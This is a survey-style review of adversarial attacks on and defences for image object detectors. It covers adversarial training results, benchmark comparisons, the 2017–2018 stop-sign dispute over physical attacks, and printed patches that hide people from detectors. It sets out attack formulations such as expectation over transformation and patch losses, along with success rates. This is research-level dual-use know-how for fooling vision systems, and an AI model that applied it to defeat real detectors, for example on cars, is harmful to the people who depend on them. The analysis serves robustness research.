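A detector's loss terms share most of the network, so an attack on one usually harms the others too. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) found that perturbing images for SSD using either the classification or the localisation loss alone made both the labels and the boxes less accurate.

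Raising a detector's classification loss and raising its localisation loss often require different changes to the same pixel. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one step would raise the classification loss by 3 units and lower the localisation loss by 2. An attack on the summed loss would brighten the pixel, because the total rises by 1, even though this lowers the localisation loss. Zhang and Wang plotted the gradients of the two losses against each other and found that they differed in size and often in direction. Adversarial training against the summed loss may therefore use weak attacks.

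To fix this, they computed two perturbations for each training image, one per loss, and trained on whichever raised the total loss more. The table shows mAP in per cent on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public dataset with 20 everyday classes, with attacks limited to changing each colour value by at most 8 steps. DAG is an older attack that targets the class scores.

| Perturbations used in training | Clean images | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG |
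|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| From the classification loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| From the localisation loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| From the sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| The more damaging of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Training on the summed loss gave the lowest clean score of any model and the lowest score of any defended model under the classification attack. The model trained on localisation alone scored 11 points lower against DAG than the one trained on classification alone. But it scored slightly higher against the classification attack, even though the other model was trained on that attack.

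Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, described another conflict, between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. When they took a detector trained by Zhang and Wang's method and trained it a little further on attacked images, its loss on most clean images rose. Training it a little further on clean images raised its loss on attacked ones. The conflict affected classification more than localisation.

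Dong and colleagues designed RobustDet to avoid this conflict. A small extra network estimates whether an image has been attacked, and the detector changes its filters based on that estimate. They reported 75.4 per cent mAP on clean images and 41.5 per cent under a classification attack, far above any earlier defence.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023) re-tested that second figure in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, and it did not hold. They used the released RobustDet model and attack code, kept the cap at 8, and changed only the size of each attack step, from 8 to 2. RobustDet's score fell to 0.7 per cent, below the 1.3 per cent of an SSD with no defence. The extra network detected only large changes, so an attack that moved in several small steps got past it. Dong and colleagues' measurements of the conflict may still hold, since they made them on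 a different model, but the evidence that RobustDet removes the conflict does not. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses the original scores, ranking RobustDet above the earlier defences on both clean and attacked images.

The re-test also cast doubt on how much the conflict between loss terms matters in practice. Li and colleagues trained one SSD model by Zhang and Wang's method and another by ordinary adversarial training on the summed loss. Under Li and colleagues' classification attack, the models scored 19.6 and 20.7 per cent respectively, so Zhang and Wang's method lost the advantage of nearly 11 points it had in the table above. The attack may not fully explain this change, because Li and colleagues started from a detector already trained on clean images, whereas Zhang and Wang trained theirs from scratch.

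### Why earlier results could not be compared

Detector research had no shared test comparable to RobustBench. Winter and colleagues reviewed the published attacks and found that they used different datasets and defined both success and the perturbation cap differently. In an attack called EBAD, a setting of $\epsilon = 10$ means that no colour value changes by more than 10 steps. In another, CAA, the same setting limits each round of the search, and the largest change in a finished image averaged 44 steps. In a third, OSFD, a setting of 5 produced a largest change of 7.

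Some attacks depended heavily on details of the software. TOG, an early attack, reduced one implementation of the YOLOv3 detector from 78.7 to 1.9 per cent mAP, but another implementation of the same design only from 75.8 to 59.5. AFOG, designed for transformer detectors, cut the mAP of one such model to 13.2 per cent, but when Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, it rose back to 66.6. A camera pipeline that resizes frames could therefore undo such an attack even if nobody intended the resizing as a defence.

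Their own benchmark runs four attacks against seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on the same VOC photographs. CAA and EBAD are relabelling attacks. OSFD distorts the network's internal features without aiming at any particular error. PhantomSponges adds phantom objects, using one fixed perturbation for every image.

Besides mAP, the benchmark reports two scores meant to separate errors of place from errors of class. $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a sailing boat labelled as a ferry still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects for which the highest-scoring overlapping box has the right class:

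$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{objects found with the right class}}{\text{all real objects}}$$

In the harbour example, with its threshold of 0.25, the CSR is one in three. Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but by this formula a hidden boat lowers it just as a relabelled one does. It is therefore better to read CSR together with $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$. EBAD lowered YOLOv3's CSR by 51.0 per cent and its $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ by 19.5 per cent, as one would expect if most objects kept their boxes but lost their correct labels. After OSFD, YOLOv3 had an $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ of 5.2 per cent but a CSR of 25.6 per cent. It still detected and correctly classified about a quarter of the objects, so much of the damage must have come from false boxes with high scores.

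PhantomSponges shows a weakness of average precision. The attack is designed to fill the image with false objects, yet it lowered YOLOv3's mAP by only 16.0 per cent. A false box lowers average precision only if it scores higher than some of the correct ones. A detector could therefore fill an operator's screen with false objects and still have a fairly high mAP.

The benchmark also measures how visible each attack is, using $L_2$ distance and LPIPS. LPIPS passes both versions of the image through a trained network and compares their internal features. It matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. Winter and colleagues informally judge changes to be hard to notice below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and obvious above 0.3, but they did not test this on viewers.

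Winter and colleagues argue that the usual cap on the largest change is a poor guide to visibility, and their main example is OSFD. It has the smallest largest change of any attack tested, 7 steps, yet an LPIPS of 0.20 when built on YOLOv3, against 0.11 for EBAD at 10 steps. The example is weaker than it looks, because they took the largest change at the attack's own resolution and the other figures after resizing the image back, so some of the visible difference probably comes from the resizing. They measured an $L_2$ distance of 8,256, but changing all 562,500 colour values in a typical 500 by 375 pixel VOC photograph by 7 steps gives only $7 \times \sqrt{562{,}500} = 5{,}250$.

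### Transfer to newer detectors

The next table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost under attack. The brackets name the detector on which Winter and colleagues built the attack. They always built CAA on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together.

| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA, setting 30 | EBAD, setting 30 (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
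| YOLOv3 (convolutional) | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN (convolutional) | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| DETR (convolutional) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN (transformer) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 |
| YOLOX (convolutional) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| DINO (transformer) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer detectors such as DINO. In the last column, however, OSFD reduced DINO's mAP from 89.6 to about 54 per cent without access to the model, so "fail" is too strong there. They built that version of the attack on a Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone, from the same family as DINO's.

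It is also unclear whether the transformer explains the robustness. DETR uses a transformer to turn features into boxes, and OSFD removed about 90 per cent of its mAP. The Mask R-CNN in the test has a transformer backbone, and it lost 85.5 per cent to the version of OSFD built on YOLOv3. YOLOX contains no transformer, yet it resisted CAA and EBAD better than DETR or Mask R-CNN did. DINO uses transformers in both its backbone and its detection stage, but it also had the highest clean score in the test, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of the transformers from that of higher clean accuracy.

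Li and colleagues built attacks on several detectors and tried each on the others. Attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone but different box-producing layers than between detectors with different backbones. If the same holds for OSFD, we would expect it to succeed more against DINO when built on a Swin model, as it did. An attacker who guesses the backbone correctly may not need to know which detector uses it.

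Resistance to transferred attacks is also weak evidence of resistance to an attacker with full access, and Winter and colleagues built none of their attacks on DINO. Li and colleagues directly attacked a related transformer detector, DN-DETR. With a cap of only 4 steps, its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 (AP50) fell from 61.9 to 0.2 per cent. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) likewise reports that attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformers, but that detection collapses under small perturbations aimed at a transformer's attention layers, which weigh the parts of an image against each other. A low transfer rate to DINO is therefore useful to an operator who can keep the model's design secret, but it isn't evidence that the model is robust.

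### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues then retrained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked VOC photographs, first with one attack at a time and then with mixtures. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP in per cent. Each row's lowest figure is also that model's lowest across all eight attack settings in the main comparison.

| Retrained on | Clean images | CAA, setting 30 | EBAD, setting 50 | OSFD |
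|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean VOC images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA, setting 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| EBAD, setting 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

The model trained on the mixture did slightly worse than the specialist model against each of the two attacks in the mixture, but its lowest score against any attack was 64.8, while no model trained on a single attack had a lowest score above 53.5. It also scored 69.6 against CAA, which was absent from its training set, and beat the model trained on CAA. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to combining an attack on class labels with one that also disrupts localisation. Faster R-CNN followed the same pattern.

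Mixing clean images into the training set reduced robustness far more than it improved accuracy on clean photographs. Cutting the share of CAA images from 100 to 25 per cent raised YOLOv3's score on clean photographs by 2.0 points but lowered its score against OSFD by 30.0. Even retraining on clean VOC images alone helped somewhat, probably because the original model had learned from a different dataset. A fair estimate of what adversarial training adds should therefore use the model retrained on clean images as its baseline.

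Winter and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed the attacks against each retrained detector. In the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues proposed, the attack adapts as the model changes. If the test images here came from attacks on the original YOLOv3, the table shows resistance only to those attacks, and attacking the retrained model directly might lower its scores much further. Some of the scores suggest that the attacks were not recomputed. The model trained on EBAD scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images attacked with a weaker setting of EBAD, but an attack aimed at that model should not have raised its score.

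Results from Li and colleagues suggest how large the difference could be. They computed their attacks against the defended detector itself, and their Faster R-CNN scored 32.2 per cent under a classification attack capped at 8 steps. Winter and colleagues' Faster R-CNN, trained on the mixture and tested on the same VOC photographs with the same type of backbone, never fell below 62 per cent, even against EBAD images that allowed changes of 50 steps. The two groups trained their models differently, so the 30-point gap has more than one cause. But the higher figure does not show that Winter and colleagues' defence is better.

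### Starting from a robust classifier

Most detectors begin with a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Researchers have already produced many adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, so the easiest way to build a robust detector would be to use one as the backbone. This is also the most direct test of whether robustness learned in classification carries over to detection.

Swapping in a robust backbone adds almost no robustness on its own. In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) put one into RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, and trained the detector in the usual way on clean images. Its mAP under a ten-step attack was 0.4 per cent, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary backbone, because training on clean images had erased the robustness.

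Two changes that needed little extra computation preserved a good part of the robustness. Awais and colleagues retrained at most one of the backbone's four blocks of layers, and they let its normalisation layers, which rescale signals using running averages, update those averages on the new images. Many developers freeze these layers, but updating them doubled the score under attack, from 10.2 to 20.3 per cent. The resulting detector scored 67.1 per cent on clean VOC images, against 75.2 for an ordinary RetinaNet and 51.3 for CWAT, an earlier adversarially trained model. Awais and colleagues also describe their detector as more robust than CWAT, but their table shows it scoring slightly lower under attack, at 20.2 per cent against 22.4. A version with a short period of adversarial training at the end scored 25.2 per cent under attack and 64.8 on clean images. It took about twice as long to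 train as an ordinary detector, whereas CWAT took 13 times as long.

Li and colleagues combined a robust backbone with adversarial training of the whole detector, changing the backbone's weights more slowly than the rest. An ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 80.4 per cent on clean VOC images and 0.1 under their classification attack. Adversarial training from an ordinary backbone gave 58.5 and 19.0, and starting from a robust backbone raised these to 69.7 and 32.2. One likely reason is that adversarial training needs many examples, and ImageNet has over a million photographs while the VOC training set has 16,551.

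The quality of the classifier also mattered. On ImageNet, with a cap of 4 steps, a robust ConvNeXt-T backbone classified 48.8 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack, and a robust ResNet-50 classified 36.4 per cent correctly. Li and colleagues built three kinds of detector on each backbone and attacked them on COCO with the same cap.

| Detector | AP50 under attack, ResNet-50 | AP50 under attack, ConvNeXt-T |
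|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 25.2 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 27.7 | 32.0 |

The two columns can be compared directly because the detector, data, cap and attack are the same and only the backbone changes. The more robust classifier produced the more robust detector in all three cases, while the choice of detector made little difference. The 36.4 per cent on ImageNet and the 25.5 on COCO can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of correct labels under AutoAttack and the second is a combined score for boxes and labels under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Li and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack on detectors because they found it too slow and partly specific to classification. A classifier's robust accuracy can therefore help a developer choose a backbone, but it doesn't predict the detector's score.

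The drop in accuracy is large for small objects, which COCO defines as those covering less area than a 32-by-32-pixel square. An ordinary Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 24.3 per cent on these objects (averaged over several IoU levels). The robust version built on ResNet-50 had 15.0 per cent on clean images and 5.6 per cent under attack. For a vessel that needs to detect distant boats, the loss on clean images may matter more than the gain under attack, because the loss applies all the time.

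### Patches, weather and moving cameras

Winter and colleagues left out physical attacks because printing, lighting and camera angle are hard to reproduce across laboratories. They also left out patches, because a patch is visible by design and has to be judged by its size and appearance. They left open how to design a standard benchmark for patches. The main comparison also contains no attack designed purely to hide objects, because no recent patch-free attack of this kind had published code. For collision avoidance on a boat, this is probably the most important omission. VOC also has a single class for all boats, so mistaking a ferry for a motorboat would not count as an error.

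Every test image is a separate still photograph, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an error would last long enough to mislead a tracker. It also doesn't show whether a detector trained on attacked VOC photographs would stay robust in fog, at night or with another sensor. Winter and colleagues list changes in weather, lighting and sensor as open questions.

Computing time limits how far the results apply to video. On the graphics card used in the benchmark, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84, and each image needed its own perturbation. A camera recording 25 frames a second leaves 0.04 seconds per frame. PhantomSponges can reuse one perturbation on every frame, but it was the weakest attack in most of the tests, removing between 2.3 and 19.1 per cent of a detector's mAP.

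## The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

The first direct argument over whether these attacks matter to a camera on a moving car was about stop signs. By mid-2017, researchers had fooled image classifiers with photographs of altered pictures they had printed, but they had taken the photographs from close up. Four researchers at the University of Illinois objected that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. Their paper drew a reply within a week and a series of competing experiments over the next year and a half. The detectors were early YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN, which are long out of date, so the numbers below don't describe any current model.

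### Printed signs at two distances

For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) took 180 photographs of real stop signs from a car window. They used three digital methods to attack YOLO on 100 of the photographs. To make the attacks more likely to succeed, they allowed far larger changes than usual, 51 steps out of 255 for the fast gradient sign method. They then cropped the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because a sheet of A4 is much smaller than a stop sign, they treated these distances as equivalent to a few metres on the road.

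They used another 30 pictures to attack a road-sign classifier, then printed the altered pictures and tested YOLO on them. The table shows the percentage of prints in which YOLO found a stop sign.

| Print | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, first 100 | 65 | 28 |
| Fast gradient sign, built on YOLO | 57 | 29 |
| Repeated small steps, built on YOLO | 29 | 27 |
| L-BFGS (an older search method), built on YOLO | 34 | 33 |
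| Unaltered, other 30 | 67 | 30 |
| Fast gradient sign, built on the classifier | 47 | 7 |
| Repeated small steps, built on the classifier | 40 | 20 |
| L-BFGS, built on the classifier | 67 | 34 |

The attack with repeated small steps more than halved YOLO's detection rate at half a metre but made almost no difference at 1.5 metres. YOLO found only 28 of the 100 unaltered prints at the longer distance, so the attack had few detections to remove, though Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the pattern. The fast gradient sign attack built on the classifier, however, got stronger with distance, which they attributed to its coarser pattern. They concluded that each attack works best at a particular distance.

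They also printed larger versions, still smaller than a real sign, fixed them one at a time to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, while YOLO processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it reported a sports ball for two frames and a stop sign in all the others. In a small test of viewing angles, with the camera about 20 centimetres from a print, it reported a toilet from one angle and a stop sign from the rest. They argued that a car could therefore tolerate a few bad frames by taking a majority vote over recent ones.

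Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient because it tried to change every output of the network, including the box coordinates, instead of only the stop-sign score. More importantly, none of the three methods accounted for changes in distance or angle. The experiment showed that attacks designed for one fixed view fail when the view changes. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could design a pattern that would work from most views. If no one could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

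### Expectation over transformation

The AI laboratory OpenAI replied on 17 July 2017 with *Robust adversarial inputs*. It agreed that ordinary attacks are fragile: enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2 per cent made the attack fail. But it also presented pictures that kept fooling a classifier as the scale and viewing angle changed. Quartz reported that week, in *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, that the work took five days. The pictures answered the point about distance and angle, but their target was an image classifier, so they didn't show that a detector could be fooled.

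The method is expectation over transformation, which the first section described in outline. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wrote it as

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one. Each $t$ is a possible change to the view, such as turning the picture by 10 degrees, shrinking it by a third or darkening it. $T$ is the distribution from which the designer draws these changes. The first term is the log-probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, averaged over the changes in $T$. The second term penalises visible differences $d$ between the two pictures, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. At every step, the program draws new samples from $T$, averages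 the gradient over them and adjusts the picture. An ordinary attack is the special case where $T$ contains only one view.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 2 as a turtle and 16 as something else. They also coloured a baseball to pass as an espresso, and the classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10.

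The method gives no guarantee for views outside $T$. For the turtle, $T$ covered every rotation and large changes in brightness, but the longest simulated camera distance was only 1.2 times the shortest. As a car drives from 40 feet away from a sign to 5 feet away, the sign grows eightfold in the camera's view.

Two tests of the same printed pattern can give very different success rates, both correct, if they cover different distances. Suppose a designer samples distances between 5 and 15 metres, and the resulting pattern hides a sign in 90 per cent of views in that range but never from farther away. A car then approaches at constant speed and films the sign from 60 metres down to 5. Only 10 of those 55 metres lie in the sampled range, so the pattern hides the sign in about 16 per cent of the frames.

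An attacker can sample a wider range of viewing conditions, but Athalye and colleagues found that this generally requires a larger, more visible change to the object. If the range is wide enough, no pattern works. The samples also have to resemble what a camera records, including the printer's colour errors. A pattern with a high average success rate can still fail completely at one distance, and some distances matter more than others for a car approaching a junction.

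### Stickers that fooled a sign classifier

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) also averaged over many views. They drew some samples from photographs of real signs because they thought simulation alone might miss physical effects. They restricted the changes to the sign itself, and in one version to a few black and white stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art.

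The researchers attacked two road-sign classifiers that they had trained themselves. One recognised 17 types of US sign with 91 per cent accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with US stop signs in place of German ones, and was 95.7 per cent accurate. An attempt counted as a success only if the classifier classified the altered sign as the speed limit they had chosen and also recognised an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

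In stationary tests from 5 to 40 feet, the stickers caused the US classifier to label a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 combinations of distance and angle. In video from a car driving at up to 20 miles an hour, they succeeded in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames. Against the German classifier, they succeeded in 80 per cent of the stationary tests and 87.5 per cent of the frames from the car. A full-size poster over the sign fooled the US classifier every time in both settings. Graffiti-style lettering succeeded in 66.7 per cent of the stationary tests.

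These results answered the objection about distance and angle for classifiers, but only on images that a person had first cropped to the sign. On the road, a detector has to find the sign first. Eykholt and colleagues later cropped the images semi-randomly, keeping most or all of the sign in view. With the stickers on the sign, the US classifier gave the chosen label in 70 per cent of cases and some wrong label in 90 per cent. For the German classifier, the figures were 60 and 100 per cent. Eykholt and colleagues said that attacks on detectors were outside the scope of this work.

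### The same stickers in front of a detector

In October 2017, the Illinois group ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' own pictures and videos. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detectors found every altered sign in the published pictures and detected the altered signs in the videos about as well as the real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates, saying that the effect was too strong to need significance testing.

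They offered four reasons why a classifier is a poor stand-in for a detector:

- Cropping tightly to a sign and resizing the crop removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the classifier had an easier set of views to deal with.
- The classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each YOLO prediction drew on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker might have to change more pixels.
- A detector's boxes are never exactly on the object, so the pattern appears at a slightly different place in the box each time.
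- A detector also sees what surrounds the sign.

The experiment can't show which of these reasons mattered, or whether any did. The stickers were optimised against two small networks trained on road signs, and YOLO and Faster R-CNN were different networks trained on different data. As the previous section showed, attacks often fail to transfer even between two detectors. The stickers might have failed on another road-sign classifier too. Isolating the effect of detection would have required optimising a pattern against the detector itself.

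In October 2017, Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, but that they were not claiming detectors were "necessarily immune".

### Patterns built for detectors

Two months later they produced one themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed real stop signs while approaching them and searched for a single pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score on average across the frames. All three of their patterns worked when pasted in digitally, and the detector found the sign in only 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames. They then printed the patterns and drove past them. The two milder patterns hid the sign only occasionally. The third, which altered the sign drastically, hid it more often, but its success depended heavily on the background. The table adds together the results for the third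 pattern's dark and bright versions.

| Background and distance | Altered sign detected | Ordinary sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, far | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Trees, medium | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Trees, near | 8 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Sky, far | 14 of 55 | 20 of 51 |
| Sky, medium | 3 of 26 | 15 of 26 |
| Sky, near | 48 of 51 | 45 of 51 |

The pattern failed against the sky and close up. It worked at every distance against trees, but Lu and colleagues acknowledged that poor contrast with the leaves might have been partly responsible. The ordinary sign was also harder to detect because it was 20 inches across, while the patterned one was 30, which probably makes the attack look weaker than it was. When they restricted the changes to a small area, as a sticker would, the attack mostly failed. They suggested that a detector's box-prediction step acts as a natural defence.

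That same month, the group behind the stickers claimed in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that they could fool YOLO and that the same attack transferred to Faster R-CNN. They withheld their algorithm for a later paper.

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) then adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN. The attack can fail if the detector still classifies even one proposed region as a stop sign, so Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over all the regions as well as over the sampled views. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

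They made three conspicuous stop signs, one to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball and one to cause any error. Indoors, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Outdoors, they drove towards each sign across a car park at 5 to 15 miles an hour, starting about 200 feet away, with an ordinary stop sign beside it for comparison. The detector found the ordinary sign in every frame. The table shows success rates in per cent.

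| Printed sign | Indoors, not read as a stop sign | Indoors, chosen label | Outdoors, not read as a stop sign | Outdoors, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 93 | 87 | 99.8 | 47 |
| "Sports ball" | 93 | 40 | 100 | 36 |
| Any error | 73 | n/a | 100 | n/a |

In most of the outdoor frames, the detector reported nothing where the altered sign stood. The attack was meant to change the sign's label, but it mainly hid the sign. The same video of the "person" sign therefore gives a success rate of 47 per cent if the detector must label the sign a person, or 99.8 per cent if it must only fail to report a stop sign. The indoor rates are also based only on the highest-scoring label. In 3 of the 15 indoor photographs of the "person" sign, the detector still returned a stop-sign box, and a car that acted on that box would stop.

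All three signs failed from 60 degrees to the side. Chen and colleagues explained that they had not simulated the distortion of a sign seen at an angle. Attacks built with expectation over transformation can fail under conditions left out of the simulation, and a straight drive across a car park doesn't test for this one. The angle doesn't explain every difference between the indoor and outdoor results. The "any error" sign failed indoors from straight ahead at 25 and 40 feet but evaded the detector in all 367 outdoor frames.

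*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) presented the method the group had held back. YOLO v2 returned 1,805 candidate boxes per image, and the attack lowered the highest stop-sign score among them until all the stop-sign scores fell below the detection threshold. In early trials, the pattern stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture. The group fixed this by placing and rotating the sign at random during the optimisation. They also favoured smoother patterns, which worked from farther away.

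They filmed a poster and a pair of stickers, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the camera's view, and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attacks transferred. The table gives the percentage of frames with no stop sign detected.

| Attack | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2, attacked directly | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| Stickers | YOLO v2, attacked directly | 85.0 | 63.5 |
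| Poster | Faster R-CNN, by transfer | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Stickers | Faster R-CNN, by transfer | 58.9 | 18.9 |

Every rate fell outdoors, and the rates for transferred attacks fell the most. Even these figures may overstate the attack's success. The tables contain no figure for an unaltered sign, so some of the misses could be the detector's ordinary errors. Faster R-CNN ran with a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, so it discarded boxes that would have counted as detections under the 30 per cent threshold that Chen and colleagues used. The videos also begin only 30 feet from the sign, a distance a car covers in about a second at 20 miles an hour, so the detector would have had most of its chances to detect the sign before then.

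Chen and colleagues had less success transferring their attack to other detectors. They ran seven others on their indoor photographs, and all seven detected the "any error" sign as a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 photographs. With the "person" sign, three of the detectors found a stop sign in only 1, 2 and 4 photographs, but the other four found one in 11 or more.

Eykholt and colleagues also tried a phantom attack, using stickers on a wall and a cupboard. YOLO v2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary.

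### Two claims that the dispute ran together

The title "No need to worry" covered two claims. The first was that an attack built for a classifier does not work on a detector without changes. The second was that nobody can attack a detector with a physical object.

Eykholt and colleagues in effect confirmed that stop-sign attacks built for classifiers did not carry over to detectors, since they had to change both the loss and the sampled views before their method worked on YOLO. The evidence covers only one kind of sign, two classifiers and two detectors. It supports the practical rule that a success rate measured on cropped signs should not be quoted for a detector, but it doesn't prove that transfer is impossible.

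The claim that detectors are safe from physical attack proved false. The Illinois group had stopped short of making it in October 2017 and provided a counterexample in December. A year later, *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) reported both hiding and phantom attacks on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and other researchers moved on to patches worn on clothing. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, still calls the altered signs "currently not dangerous" to detectors and soon after describes detectors as vulnerable too. Both statements are accurate, because the signs in the first were designed to fool classifiers.

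Lu and colleagues' majority vote would have found the sign with the transferred stickers outdoors, where Faster R-CNN detected it in about 81 per cent of frames. It would have missed the sign under the poster built for YOLO v2, because YOLO detected that sign in only 27.5 per cent of outdoor frames. In the car park, the vote would have had almost no detections to count.

The attacks that worked were also easy to see. When Chen and colleagues made their signs less conspicuous, the share of indoor photographs in which the detector didn't detect a stop sign fell from 93 to 13 per cent for the "person" version and from 93 to 53 per cent for the "sports ball" version. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) likewise says that attacks on detectors need changes large enough for a camera to capture, and that these changes stand out on a plain road sign.

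If the change is that visible, an attacker has easier options. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that anyone can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, with no knowledge of neural networks. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have one don't, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a strong objection to treating the stop-sign attack as a major new danger, but it doesn't make the detectors more reliable, and it assumes that the rest of the car does cope when a sign is missed. These experiments couldn't test that assumption because they measured a detector's output on video and no car acted on it. Later researchers were able to test it on production cars.

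## Printed patches on people and objects

Hiding a person from an object detector is a demanding test of whether a printed patch works in real scenes. People bend and turn, their clothes fold, and a patch on the chest leaves the face, hands and legs visible. A stop sign is an easier target because it is flat and rigid, and an attacker can recolour most of it. Several groups have measured how much of a patch's effect is lost when someone prints it, wears it and walks in front of a camera.

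### A pattern trained to hide people

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, optimised a rectangular pattern, about the shape of a torso, to stop detectors from finding people. They began with 10,000 COCO photographs of people. At each step, a program pasted the pattern over every person the detector had found, with random changes in brightness, contrast, angle and position (expectation over transformation again). It then adjusted the pattern to reduce this loss:

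$$L(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\{S_i(R_\theta(I,P)) + 1,\; 0\}^2$$

Here $I$ is a photograph, $P$ is the pattern, and $R_\theta$ pastes the pattern in with random changes $\theta$. $S_i$ is the detector's raw score for candidate box $i$, and a positive score means that the detector classifies the box as containing a person (or, in Faster R-CNN, any object). A candidate scoring 2 adds 9 to the loss, one at −0.5 adds 0.25, and one at −3 adds nothing. The loss therefore counts every candidate that might still become a box and leaves out those that the detector has clearly rejected. This suits a hiding attack, which fails if the detector keeps even one candidate.

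Wu and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN. The table shows AP for people, in per cent, with each patch pasted in digitally. A lower AP means a stronger attack.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Part of a Seurat painting | 43.4 | 62.6 | 51.6 |
| Built on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |
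| Built on YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Built on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Built on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together | 17.5 | 39.0 | 23.2 |

The pattern built on YOLOv2 was slightly more effective against Faster R-CNN than the pattern built on Faster R-CNN itself. Optimising against both detectors together produced a pattern that was weaker against all three detectors tested.

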